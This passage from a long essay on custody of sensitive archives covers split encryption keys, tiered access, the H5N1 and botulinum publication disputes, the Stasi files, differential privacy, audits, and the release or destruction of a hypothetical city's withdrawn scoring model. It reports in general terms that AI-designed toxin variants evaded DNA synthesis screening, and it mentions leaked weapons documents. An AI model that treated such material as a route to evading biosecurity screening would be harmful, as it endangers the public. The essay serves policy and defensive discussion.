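In draft calls in 2023 and 2025, NIST asked researchers for methods that let several holders sign or decrypt together without ever assembling the key. Such methods would protect the files the holders haven't opened, but once the holders decrypt a file, someone in the room has a readable copy that the methods can't protect.

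A custodian can already encrypt each item with its own key and divide every key separately, so that a copied key exposes only one item. Each holder then has more shares to look after, but dozens of them fit in one envelope. The archive still needs separate rules for when the holders should agree to use their shares.

### Key holders for the invented city

The city most needs to divide the key to the model weights, because they are the only part its next government would still need to run the model again. The national archive keeps the encrypted weights but holds no share of the key. Five other institutions hold the shares, and any three of them can rebuild the key.

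| Holder | Where it is | Why the city chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A court | The city's own country | It will hear the residents' claims |
| The lawyers' professional association | The city's own country | Its members pay for it, so the government can't cut its budget |
| A university | A second country | Its researchers know how to test such models |
| A human rights archive | A third country | It has experience with records of abuse |
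| Another country's national archive | A fourth country | It will probably still exist in sixty years |

No country has more than two shares, so no single government can collect enough to rebuild the key or destroy enough to make it unrecoverable. The three foreign holders could rebuild the key without help from anyone in the city's own country, but they would still need the encrypted file.

The arrangement will be slow. A resident who wants a court to test the model will need help from at least one foreign institution, which may be busy or may no longer care about the case. The city could make testing easier by giving a third share to another body in its own country, but a future national government might then collect all three domestic shares and take the encrypted weights from its own archive. The faster version is reasonable if the city fears only its own successors.

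IANA publishes its holders' names because the DNS root depends on public trust. The city should name the five institutions but not the employees who keep the shares, since a government that wanted the weights could threaten those employees.

Like the IACR's election, the list of scores depends on every holder keeping its part. Linking a score to a resident requires both the national archive's numbered scores and the court's table of names. If each office has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its part, the chance of losing the list is 19 percent. The city can reduce that risk by using Shamir's scheme to divide a copy of the court's table itself among the same five holders. The court would keep using its own copy to answer residents, and any three holders could reconstruct the table if a fire destroyed that copy.

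## Deciding who may see what

Any three of the five institutions that share the invented city's key can open the model weights, so they need rules for when to agree to do so. The city archive, the national archive and the court also need rules, because residents, researchers and officials will ask for different parts of the files. Refusing everyone would be little different from destroying the evidence, but an archive that trusts every plausible applicant will eventually give access to someone who shouldn't have it.

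In 2011 the US government tried to arrange this kind of selective access for two papers on bird flu, and failed.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by May 2012 it had killed 357 of the 604 people confirmed to have caught it, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012). In 2011 two research groups, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, each found genetic changes that let a form of the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a substitute for people. Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier his to *Science*. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both groups, but didn't realise the results could be misused until the papers reached the journals.

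The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed the papers that autumn. It recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also asked the government to find a secure way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The journals were willing to consider leaving out the details, but only if there was a secure way to share them.

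The government didn't find a way to limit the flu papers' details to approved readers in time. As Gottron and Shea explain, somebody would have had to store the details, send them across borders lawfully, vet current and future researchers, and punish anyone who passed the details on. Secrecy also threatened an international agreement under which countries that supply flu samples share in the benefits of the research. Some of those countries might have stopped sending samples. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, a WHO meeting in February 2012 concluded that sharing the papers only with approved readers was impractical, and many flu researchers had already seen them.

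The advisers gave reasons other than the lack of an access system for changing their minds. When they met again in March 2012, they asked about the system and learned that officials were still looking for one, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). But NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) attributes the change to revised papers and new information. To the majority, the revised papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The majority also thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain, and that redaction could damage international cooperation.

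The board supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The journals published them in May and June 2012. Neither paper was redacted, but both differed slightly from the versions that had alarmed the board in 2011.

The six dissenters had heard the same briefings as the majority but concluded that someone could soon misuse Fouchier's paper. NSABB later acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". An archive that relies on a committee should therefore decide in advance how to handle a split vote. If a third of the members think a release could be catastrophic, the committee should at least look for a safer way to answer the request.

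The editors of *Science* supported an international system to give access to readers with a need to know, but *Nature* decided that it would not redact key findings or send them only to selected readers. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, explained the decision at a 2016 meeting described in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). He asked who would hold the information, who would choose the readers and by what criteria, and how anything sent to a university could stay confidential. He also argued that redaction prevents other scientists from checking the work.

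### The access scheme for the toxin study

Thirteen years after the bird flu papers, *Science* accepted a paper with restrictions: only approved readers can get its most sensitive data. The paper grew out of a case study that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues prepared for an October 2023 workshop. They used AI to generate altered versions of the toxin ricin and sent the sequences to four companies that make DNA to order. Nearly all the sequences passed the companies' safety screening, according to The Tech (2025). A White House biosecurity official who saw the case study at the workshop told the researchers they probably shouldn't distribute it.

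The full study tested screening software on more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the software didn't catch them consistently, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. This part of the work took place on computers, so it doesn't prove that the variants would be toxic. The team spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies and others to improve the software, and delayed publication until the improvements were in wide use. WBHM reports that the updated software still misses a small fraction of the variants.

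Both screening companies and attackers could use the records of what got through to find the remaining gaps. But leaving out too much detail makes a paper impossible to check, and a first version of this paper failed because it was too vague to reproduce. Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to publish. It then gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

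The scheme sorts data and code into several levels, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of secrecy before they receive anything.

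The arrangement answers most of the questions that defeated the plan for the bird flu papers.

| Question in 2012 | Answer for the toxin study |
|---|---|
| Who holds the details? | IBBIS, or a trusted successor if it can't continue |
| Who may have them? | Scientists with a relevant use for them |
| Who decides? | A committee of biosecurity experts |
| What stops readers from passing them on? | A signed agreement |

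The signed agreement is the weakest part. IBBIS could sue a reader who broke it, but the material would already have leaked, and the reader might live in a country where a lawsuit would be difficult.

The toxin study was also an easier case. The researchers had kept its results confidential from the start, whereas many flu researchers had read the bird flu papers before anyone tried to restrict them. Relatively few people need a list of screening failures, but health officials worldwide might have needed to know the flu mutations. The scheme therefore doesn't prove that the 2012 plan could have worked.

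*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes an unnamed organisation whose material closely matches that of the toxin study. The organisation expected to spend time checking every applicant, and money on lawyers for the agreements and for export law. Export law is a particular problem for restricted research. In the United States, research that scientists ordinarily publish is exempt from export controls, but it can lose the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. Showing the research to a foreign student may then require a licence, even inside the country.

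Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and the review of requests in perpetuity. Such a fund needs C ÷ r, where C is the yearly cost and r is the return after inflation. A hypothetical scheme that costs $100,000 a year needs about $3.3 million if the fund earns 3 percent after inflation. If costs rise 1 percent a year faster than inflation, it needs C ÷ (r − 1%), which is $5 million. A small error in forecasting costs could therefore leave the custodian without money. An endowment is still better than a yearly grant, because the donor can't threaten to stop paying after an unwelcome decision.

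Microsoft's account doesn't include the number of requests the committee has granted or refused. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the committee turns away good scientists or approves nearly everyone. A custodian can publish these numbers every year, along with the general reasons for refusals, without revealing anything about the files.

Campbell's objection about checking the work still applies in part, because a reader who can't get approval has to trust those who can. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre raised a different problem, which restricting the toxin data doesn't address. Screening software looks for known proteins of concern, and predicting dangerous proteins that nobody has designed yet will be much harder.

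### Checking who is asking

The toxin scheme covers the data from one study. Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, propose a framework for biological AI tools in general. Its conditions depend on how dangerous the tool is and how much of it the user gets. A user may receive the whole model, or only send it questions through an interface (API) while the model stays on the developer's computers.

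| Risk level | Example | Who may have the whole model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether two proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Trained on proteins from many kinds of organism, but untested in the laboratory | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
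| 4, high | Trained on dangerous viruses and tested against new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

These levels grade finished tools, not the data covered by the Biosecurity Data Levels. A tool gets a higher level if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that no established methods exist for assigning the levels, and that many developers lack the resources for a full risk assessment.

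At level 2, the developer checks the user's email address or phone number and looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest. At level 3, someone also calls the user or checks a government identity document, and looks for publications or other signs that the user belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, the developer reads the project plan and may check the funding or contact a colleague.

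These checks help keep out impostors, but they work less well against a genuine scientist with bad intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked at a US Army biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the sender could have passed every check at level 4. A custodian should therefore limit what even readers who pass every check can take away.

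The checks also favour people at rich and famous institutions. A scientist at a new institute in a poor country may have no grant documents and few publications, and the reviewer may never have heard of the institute. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one of the experts they interviewed wanted a person to judge the evidence instead of an automatic filter. Another wanted free or cheap access for all legitimate users. The framework lets applicants without a well-known employer show that they belong to a relevant group or give a reasonable explanation of their affiliation. An archive could also let a national scientific society vouch for them.

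API access also helps because the host supplies the computers and users need less technical skill. But users have to trust the host. Some foreign researchers could not easily use a platform run by the US government, and some scientists fear that identifying themselves could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. That fear is another reason for a custodian to keep readers' names confidential.

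Delay is a smaller barrier, but it can still stop a project. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, the form for using restricted terms and sequences on its platform, says a review may take up to 30 days. That would be far too slow for a doctor treating a poisoned patient, though reasonable for a historian.

Some custodians restrict access for several reasons at once. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans to use tiered access to protect proprietary designs and clinical data as well as for biosecurity. Using one system is efficient, but an applicant may not know whether a refusal protects the public or a company's patents. The custodian should say which, so the applicant knows what to challenge.

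### People who don't have to give a reason

All these schemes treat access as a favour that applicants must earn. The UN's plan for early access to its Iraq archive was stricter, allowing only governments and international organisations to apply. Treating access as a favour would be the wrong starting point for someone whose own name is in the files.

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, left about 111 kilometres of files. Under Germany's Stasi Records Act of 1991, anyone may ask whether the files contain information about them, read it and get copies. Applicants have to prove who they are, but they don't have to explain why they want to know. More than three million people have applied. A special federal commissioner kept the files until June 2021, when the Federal Archives took them over, and the right of access didn't change.

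Before a victim reads a Stasi file, archivists black out personal information about other victims and outsiders. The names of Stasi officers and informers get less protection. A victim can learn who informed on them if the files clearly identify the informer. An informer can see the file the Stasi kept on him, but generally not the reports he wrote about others.

The act lets other people use the files only for particular purposes, and it protects victims more than Stasi staff. With few exceptions, nobody may use information about victims against them. Prosecutors can use the files for crimes connected with the old regime and for some other serious crimes, such as murder. Until the end of 2030, employers in parts of the public sector can check whether candidates for certain posts worked for the Stasi. Researchers can get copies with the names removed, and fuller information about Stasi staff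 and public figures.

The distinctions can be hard to apply when a victim is also a public figure. In 2002 Germany's Federal Administrative Court blocked the release of files on the former chancellor Helmut Kohl, whom the Stasi had spied on. Parliament then changed the law to help researchers, and in 2004 the court allowed the release of part of the material but kept the results of eavesdropping closed. Letting victims veto any release would allow politicians to keep historians from examining their public conduct, while giving victims no say would mean publishing what the Stasi had overheard.

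Germany had some advantages that other custodians lack. The state that made the files no longer existed, so the custodian had little reason to hide their contents. Archivists could also usually copy the pages about one person without releasing the rest. Giving people the same access to what a model holds about them would be much harder, because its weights don't store each resident's information separately.

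### Answering without handing over the files

A custodian can often answer a question without giving the requester a copy of the material. Under the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework, users who accept API access to a model instead of the whole model generally have to meet the conditions for the next lower risk level. An archive could similarly relax its conditions for readers who accept answers instead of copies.

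The simplest method is reading under supervision, without a camera or a phone. How well it works depends on what the reader could remember. Nobody can memorise 400,000 scores, so a supervised reader can't steal the city's list, though she could remember a few names. The most dangerous part of a weapon design may be a single idea, which a reader could remember. The method also suits short files better than long ones, as the Swiss magistrate found with his 20 binders.

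A secure research environment is better for large datasets, because the reader can analyse all the data without receiving a copy. It costs more, and whoever checks the results has to understand them, because a chart can contain the data it was drawn from, as Rotterdam's did.

In the most restrictive version, the requester never sees the material. She submits a query, and the custodian runs it for her. OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on health records, works roughly this way. Researchers write their programs using invented patient data, and the system runs those programs on the real records. This protects the records well, but the researcher may miss something she would have noticed by reading them. For example, if a column labelled "contact" sometimes means a phone call and sometimes an arrest, her results will be wrong and she may never find out.

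Biosecurity researchers have proposed something similar for companies that make DNA. The companies would keep encrypted records of their orders, and nobody would search them except in an emergency, such as an outbreak of a virus that seems to come from a laboratory. Investigators would then submit the genetic sequence and learn whether any company had made matching DNA, and for whom. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, already commit to keeping order records for at least eight years, so the proposal would mainly limit who can search them and when. Those limits matter to drug companies because their orders may reveal what they are working on.

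The difficulty is deciding what counts as an emergency. If the police could declare one on their own, they might do so in any urgent case. Dividing the key among a health agency, a court and an industry body would require all three to agree before it could be used. Investigators would also have to be careful with a negative answer, since someone could have bought the DNA from a company that keeps no records.

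### What repeated questions can reveal

Answers that are harmless alone can together reveal what the custodian meant to hide, even if the custodian refuses to release totals below ten. Suppose a researcher asks how many residents of a district scored above 80, and the answer is 12. She then asks how many residents other than 47-year-old dentists scored above 80, and the answer is 11. If the district has only one 47-year-old dentist, she now knows that he scored above 80.

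Yes-or-no questions are even more revealing. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, and each answer can halve the number that remain. Seven questions are enough to find anyone's exact score, because 2⁷ is 128.

A common defence, called differential privacy, is to add a random number to each total. The custodian chooses a value ε (epsilon) that sets how much one answer may reveal. For a count of people, the standard method adds an error that averages 1 ÷ ε in size. If ε is 0.1, answers are wrong by 10 on average. An error of that size makes little difference to a total of 20,000 but makes a total of 12 useless.

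In return, one answer can change the odds that a particular resident scored above 80 by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 1.11. The factors multiply, so k answers can change the odds by a factor of up to e^(kε). After 50 answers, the limit is e⁵, or about 148. In the worst case, a researcher who began with a 1 percent estimate that the dentist scored above 80 could reach 60 percent.

Asking the same question repeatedly also weakens the protection, because the errors average out. After 100 answers with fresh errors, the average would typically be wrong by only about 1. The custodian should store each answer and give the same one whenever the question is repeated. But a researcher can rephrase the question, so the custodian also needs to limit the total number of answers. The limit has to cover all researchers together, because they could combine their results.

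A shared limit creates a new unfairness, because the first few researchers could use it all up and leave nothing for someone who thinks of a better question in twenty years. An archive could release a fixed part of the limit every decade. It could also publish every answer it gives, so that nobody has to use part of the limit repeating someone else's question.

Adding errors works only for questions about groups. A resident who asks for her own score needs the correct number.

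### Four requests to the invented city

Suppose a resident who received a letter asks whether the model flagged her and who looked her up. She has a right to know, so she only has to prove her identity. The three offices can then answer her from their parts of the files. The log entries she receives should name the officials who looked her up, for the same reason that Stasi victims can learn who informed on them. If a page mentions other residents, the archivist should black out those references.

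Residents who ask for their own entries may be under pressure from someone else, such as an employer who tells job applicants to bring proof of a low score. In Britain it is a crime for an employer to demand certain records in this way, including health and criminal records. The city's own law may not forbid this, so the archive could let residents read their entries in private and give copies only to those who want them for a legal claim. This wouldn't protect someone whose employer is willing to invent a claim, but it would prevent employers from routinely collecting copies.

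Next, a judge wants to know whether the model penalised everyone from the resident's district. The archive should agree to a supervised re-run, which requires three of the five key holders to provide their shares. The judge needs the average difference between districts and the resident's own score, but not the weights or anyone else's score. If she asks for more, she should explain why a smaller disclosure wouldn't be enough, and the archive should be able to appeal. It shouldn't be able to ignore her the way the Swiss government ignored the magistrate.

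The city's arrangement has a weakness in this case because the court already keeps the table that links numbers to names, so sending it the complete numbered list would give it both. The national archive should send only the lines that the case requires. The judges who hear the case should be different people from the officials who keep the table.

A political scientist at a small university abroad then asks for the full list with names, to find out whether residents with high scores later lost their jobs. Her project is worthwhile, and the reviewer shouldn't count the size of her university against her. But she doesn't need to see the names. The custodians could match the scores with employment records in a secure room, give her totals with small errors added, and then destroy the matched table. That table would be more dangerous than either of its sources, so somebody independent should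 confirm that it has been destroyed.

She also wants to interview people whom the model flagged. The archive could write to them on her behalf and let them decide whether to reply. If only people with high scores received letters, anyone who saw the envelope could infer that the recipient had a high score. The archive should therefore send the same letter to a random selection of other residents.

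Finally, the police expect violence at a march and ask for the two hundred highest scores. The custodians should refuse, because granting the request would put the withdrawn system back into use. The scores are also poor evidence of who will be violent, because the model predicted who would organise protests. If one person in the city were planning an attack, a list of two hundred names would send the police to at least 199 people who weren't. If the police know of a particular suspect, they can ask a judge for a warrant and investigate what that person has done.

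A different police request could be justified. Suppose a woman reports that a former city official is stalking her, and detectives want to know whether he used the system to follow her. The log entries for his searches are evidence of what he did, and a court could order the city to release the ones about her. The detectives don't need to know her score, or who else he looked up, unless those people complain too or the judge finds a reason to widen the inquiry.

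## Checking the archive, releasing material and destroying it later

The invented city's rules on requests protect its files only while the files are intact and people follow the rules. Files can be damaged or rules ignored without anyone noticing, because years may pass between requests. The custodian therefore needs several routine checks, since each finds different problems.

### What each check can find

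In a stocktake, staff look for each catalogued folder on the shelves to find out which are missing, then check the shelves for folders that nobody listed, like the forgotten Swiss binders. In a large archive, they can check a sample. If 1 percent of the 8,500 folders in the UN's Iraq archive were missing, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But if a thief had taken a single folder, the chance would be only 3.5 percent. Staff should therefore check every folder with the highest grade and count its pages, and sample the rest.

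Recomputing the hashes shows whether any file has changed, through tampering or a failing drive. Whoever holds the deposited hashes should make the comparison. If the custodian also recorded a hash of the encrypted weights, it can check them without involving the key holders. But copying a file doesn't change its hash, so this check can't detect theft.

Someone independent of the custodian should check for misuse by comparing the access log with the approved requests. A visit that nobody approved may be an intrusion. If an approved request has no matching visit, the log may be incomplete. The reviewer doesn't need to see the archived files to do this. The custodian can test the reviewer by arranging an unapproved visit, with the court's knowledge, and checking whether the reviewer reports it.

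Files can be unusable even when all their hashes match, because the software has disappeared or the back-up never included the settings. Only a test restoration would reveal this. Staff restore the back-up under the same conditions as a supervised re-run and put the old inputs through the model again. The test creates a readable copy, so they must destroy it afterwards and record that they did.

### Signs that the arrangement is failing

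An unexplained copy means the list of copies is wrong, so the custodian should look for more. Two separate searches can give a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose one team finds 12 copies of a file and another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's copies, so it probably found about half of all copies, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16 different copies, so about four remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because a copy that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other too.

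A committee that grants every request may have stopped checking them, and one that refuses every request may have effectively closed the archive. But a short run of identical decisions is weak evidence of either problem. If a careful committee would refuse one request in five, it would still have a 33 percent chance of granting five in a row, but only about a 1 percent chance of granting twenty.

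The custodian should replace a key holder as soon as that person can't be reached. If two of the five are missing, any one of the other three can block access. A holder who answers letters but can't produce the envelope counts as missing.

An archive can lose its funding even when it is working well. The Conflict Records Research Center in Washington gave scholars access to digital copies of records that American forces had captured in Iraq and Afghanistan. It opened in 2010, served more than 200 researchers and closed in 2015 because of budget cuts, according to the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. The Wilson Center's *The Reopening of the Conflict Records Research Center Collections* reports that Congress had authorised a transfer to a university, but government lawyers halted a deal with Hoover in 2015. The journalist Steve Coll sued the Defense Department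 in 2021 and obtained part of the collection, and Hoover opened its copy in October 2024. A custodian should find a successor and settle the legal questions while it still has funding.

### The website of captured Iraqi documents

Readers at the Conflict Records Research Center had to get approval from an ethics board and sign an agreement to protect personal data. In *Reintroducing the Saddam Hussein Regime Collection of the Conflict Records Research Center*, Brill traces the caution over releasing such records to 2006, when the US government put a mass of captured Iraqi documents online.

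Republican members of Congress had pressed for the documents' release, hoping they would show how dangerous Saddam Hussein had been. The office of John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, opened the site on 16 March 2006. Kerr reports in *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist* that the head of the UN inspectors complained in April about a file containing instructions for making chemical weapons. The office removed it about a week later. Iraq had given the inspectors the same document, and the UN was restricting access to it while anyone could read it on the American website.

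In October, scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, objected to some of the nuclear papers. An unnamed official quoted in Reuters' *US scientists protested Web site nuclear data* (2006) said the complaint stayed with middle managers. The complaint did reach Negroponte's office, which removed two papers but left the site up. The office closed the whole site on 2 November, after *The New York Times* asked about it. By then the site had been open for more than seven months, and closing it did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

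Accounts differ on whether anyone had screened the documents. Negroponte's spokesman said "strict criteria" had determined what went online, while Brill calls the documents unscreened. CBS News' *U.S. Reportedly Put Key Nuke Data Online* quotes a former White House chief of staff as saying Negroponte had warned "we don't know what's in these documents". Whatever the criteria were, they evidently didn't ensure that a weapons expert read each technical paper before it went online.

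Experts consulted by the *Times* said that about a dozen of the documents amounted to a basic guide to building an atom bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* disputes the importance of this because the basics of nuclear weapons had been public for decades. That is a fair objection to the alarm over a "guide", but it doesn't show that the particular details in these documents were public. The federation itself doesn't publish detailed blueprints of working weapons, even though some can be found elsewhere.

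The warnings came from people who happened to look at the site. An official at the International Atomic Energy Agency told Kerr that its inspectors had discussed their worries about the site with each other, but the agency hadn't yet warned the United States. A custodian that publishes technical material should tell outside experts where to send warnings, and whoever receives a warning should be able to take the file down the same day.

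### The botulinum sequence

In October 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the most poisonous kind of substance known. The team had found the bacteria that make it in a sample from a sick baby, and said the available antitoxins didn't work. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the papers without the toxin's genetic sequence. Branswell reported in *Scientific American* that the journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

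The department first told reporters that federal agencies had asked for the sequence to be withheld, then admitted that this was wrong. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reports that withholding it was Arnon's idea and that the journal's editors agreed. In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014), writing for the federal health department, confirms that the government did not recommend withholding the sequence or set any condition on publication.

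Federal officials wanted the live strain so that they could test the antitoxins in the national stockpile. The CDC asked for it in 2011 and received it in January 2014. Its scientists then found that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. According to CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, the lead scientist guessed that the Californians had used an older and weaker product.

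Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), rather than Arnon's team, published the sequence in December 2014. They had consulted the CDC, whose early results suggested that the antitoxin worked, and the CDC's full study followed in June 2015. The antitoxin already existed when Arnon's team withheld the sequence, and the only thing that had changed since then was that other scientists had been able to test the claim that it wouldn't work.

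Arnon's caution was reasonable at first. Even a reviewer who opposed publishing the paper without the sequence agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, and suggested delaying the whole paper for a year or two. The serious mistake was to hold back the strain as well, because this delayed the experiment that could show whether the secrecy was necessary. Withholding the sequence also hindered diagnosis, according to a German researcher who told NPR that even part of it would have helped laboratories diagnose patients.

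Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the US biosecurity advisory board, thought the journal had been right to publish a warning without the dangerous detail. But he wanted either a neutral third party to hold such data and share it confidentially with researchers, or a sunset clause setting a date for its release. A third party is safer for most dangerous material, because a sunset clause releases it even if no antitoxin exists by then. Either would have been better than letting a team decide whether to share data that its rivals wanted.

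### The Mengele file

Josef Mengele, the SS doctor who experimented on prisoners at Auschwitz, died in 1979. The Swiss Federal Archives had a police file on him that was to stay closed until the end of 2071. Historians wanted to know whether he had visited Switzerland while he was wanted, perhaps in 1961. The Federal Intelligence Service, which decides on requests for the file, refused them for years. According to Ynetnews' *Swiss intelligence to open Josef Mengele file after decades of secrecy*, the service cited the need to protect sources, foreign intelligence material and the privacy of Mengele's descendants.

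The last refusal came in February 2026, and the historian Gérard Wettstein appealed. During the case, the service checked with the Federal Archives and learned that a government decision of 7 December 2001 applied. The decision covered files that a commission on Switzerland's role in the Second World War had examined, and officials were to open them as freely as the law allowed. The Swiss Federal Intelligence Service's *FIS publishes the Josef Mengele file* (2026) explains that the files covered are neither listed nor marked. The service announced in May that it would reconsider, made a new ruling on 8 September and published the file two days later, with some names and passages blacked out.

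The service says that it therefore could not have known that the 2001 decision covered the Mengele file. But the archives settled the question once the appeal prompted someone to ask, and officials could probably have asked before refusing. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence publishes dossier on Nazi doctor Mengele* goes too far in describing the file as, in effect, already declassified, because the decision did not open any files automatically and still allowed for protecting sources and private individuals.

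Swissinfo also reports that the 217 pages include many newspaper articles, so officials had been refusing access to a file that consisted partly of published material.

Without a list, nobody can easily tell how many other files the service has wrongly refused to open. Every decision about access should name the files it covers, and each file should have a slip recording the decisions that apply to it. Before refusing a request, the reviewer should have to confirm in writing that they have checked the slip.

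### When to release

These cases suggest three tests for release, each for a different danger. If the material could help someone cause harm, a countermeasure may make it safe to publish. Before release, someone other than the holder should have tested the countermeasure against the material itself, and the people at risk should be able to get it. For example, an antitoxin stockpiled in the United States does little for hospital patients in a country that has none.

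Material may also be safe to release because the knowledge is already public. The custodian should ask a specialist to compare the details, since two documents on the same subject can differ greatly in how much they would help someone cause harm. Even if every detail is public somewhere, a well-organised collection can still be an attention hazard. The comparison is easier for an AI model, because the custodian can check whether a model that anyone can download does the same task equally well.

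The test for releasing a file about people is whether anyone named in it, or their children, could still be harmed. Mengele was long dead, but the file on him also named officials and private individuals, so the service removed their details and released the rest.

A file that holds both weapon details and names has to pass a separate test for each before release. The custodian can release it in stages, first giving a few approved specialists a fixed time to object. The Livermore scientists recognised the danger of the nuclear papers once the papers were online, so they could presumably have recognised it beforehand if someone had asked them.

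### When and how to destroy

A custodian should destroy material only when it has fulfilled its purpose and no claim that depends on it is pending or likely. The purpose has to be specific enough to be completed, such as letting residents prove that the city wronged them. The custodian should announce the planned destruction at least a year ahead, because people may have claims they haven't made yet. If files meet both conditions for destruction and also pass the tests for release, it is better to publish them than to destroy them.

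Encrypted files can be destroyed quickly. If the custodian erases every copy of the key, nobody can read the files, even those on back-up drives that it has lost track of. If the key is split so that any three of five shares can rebuild it, destroying three shares is enough, because the remaining two reveal nothing about the key. All five holders should still destroy their shares in front of witnesses, in case a supposedly destroyed share turns up later. Any three holders could also agree to destroy the evidence, so the rules for destroying shares should be at least as strict as those for using them.

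Erasing the key leaves any unencrypted copies readable. Such copies of the invented city's model may survive on an old server, at the company that built the model, or on a computer used for a test restoration. Deleting a file from a modern drive often leaves the data in place, so the custodian should physically destroy any drive that ever held a readable version. The custodian should also delete the encrypted files, since someone may one day break the cipher.

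The archive should keep a record of the destruction that includes a placeholder for the material and states who decided to destroy it, why, who disagreed, and which copies staff looked for but couldn't find. The record should also include the file's hash, so that anyone who later finds a suspicious copy can check whether it is the same file. Custodians may be tempted to record little. Arnon, who feared hackers, told the journal's editors that his team had deleted emails that might contain sensitive information. Deleting emails may protect a secret, but it can also remove the explanation of why anyone kept it.

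### A calendar for the invented city

The city's calendar starts on the day it froze the system. Unlike the UN, the city holds its first five-yearly review in year 5.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Every three months | An outside reviewer reads the access logs |
| Every year | Staff take stock and check the hashes, the key holders' envelopes are inspected, and the city publishes the number of requests granted and refused |
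| Every five years | The holders rehearse rebuilding the key, staff carry out a test restoration, and an outside reviewer grades every item again |
| Year 10 | The code opens, unless the reviewer extends its closure |
| Year 19 | The city announces that it may destroy the list of scores and the training table, and invites claims |
| Year 20 | The city destroys both if no claim needs them, and otherwise looks again in five years |
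| Year 30 | A reviewer decides whether the weights should open, stay closed or be destroyed |
| Year 100 | The log and the letters open |

Year 20 comes from the middle case of the leak calculation, and each review should repeat that calculation with new estimates. To destroy the list, the court erases its table linking numbers to names, and the five holders destroy their shares of the copy. The national archive can keep the numbered scores, which would then show only how many residents got each score. The training table must be destroyed at the same time, because someone who obtained the weights could otherwise run them on the old data and recreate the named list.

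A hostile government may take office at any time. Outgoing officials shouldn't decide alone how to respond, because they could call any opponent hostile and destroy the evidence against themselves. The city should therefore agree in advance on events that trigger an emergency review, such as a demand for names, the dismissal of the chief archivist or a proposal to repeal the closure law. Any key holder should be able to call the review. Because a new government may act within days, the holders should be able to order reversible steps, such as moving files, on fairly weak evidence. Destroying the last copy of anything should require much stronger evidence.

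If the city government alone is hostile, the log and the letters are the most exposed, because they are in the city's archive. The city should move them to the national archive before the new government takes office. The weights and the list can stay where they are, outside the city's control.

A hostile national government is more dangerous because it could take both the numbered scores from the national archive and the table of names from the court. In that case, the court should erase its own copy of the table. The three foreign holders could still rebuild the table from their shares, so the evidence would survive, while the two shares left in the country would be useless on their own. Residents couldn't get answers about their scores until the foreign holders judged it safe to restore the table.

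The same government could put the training table back together, because both parts are in the country. The city should therefore encrypt a copy of the table in advance, divide the key among the five holders and store the copy abroad. The court and the national archive could then erase their parts in an emergency. The city should also store a copy of the encrypted weights abroad. The government couldn't read the weights in the national archive, but it could delete them, which would destroy the best evidence of how the model had treated people.
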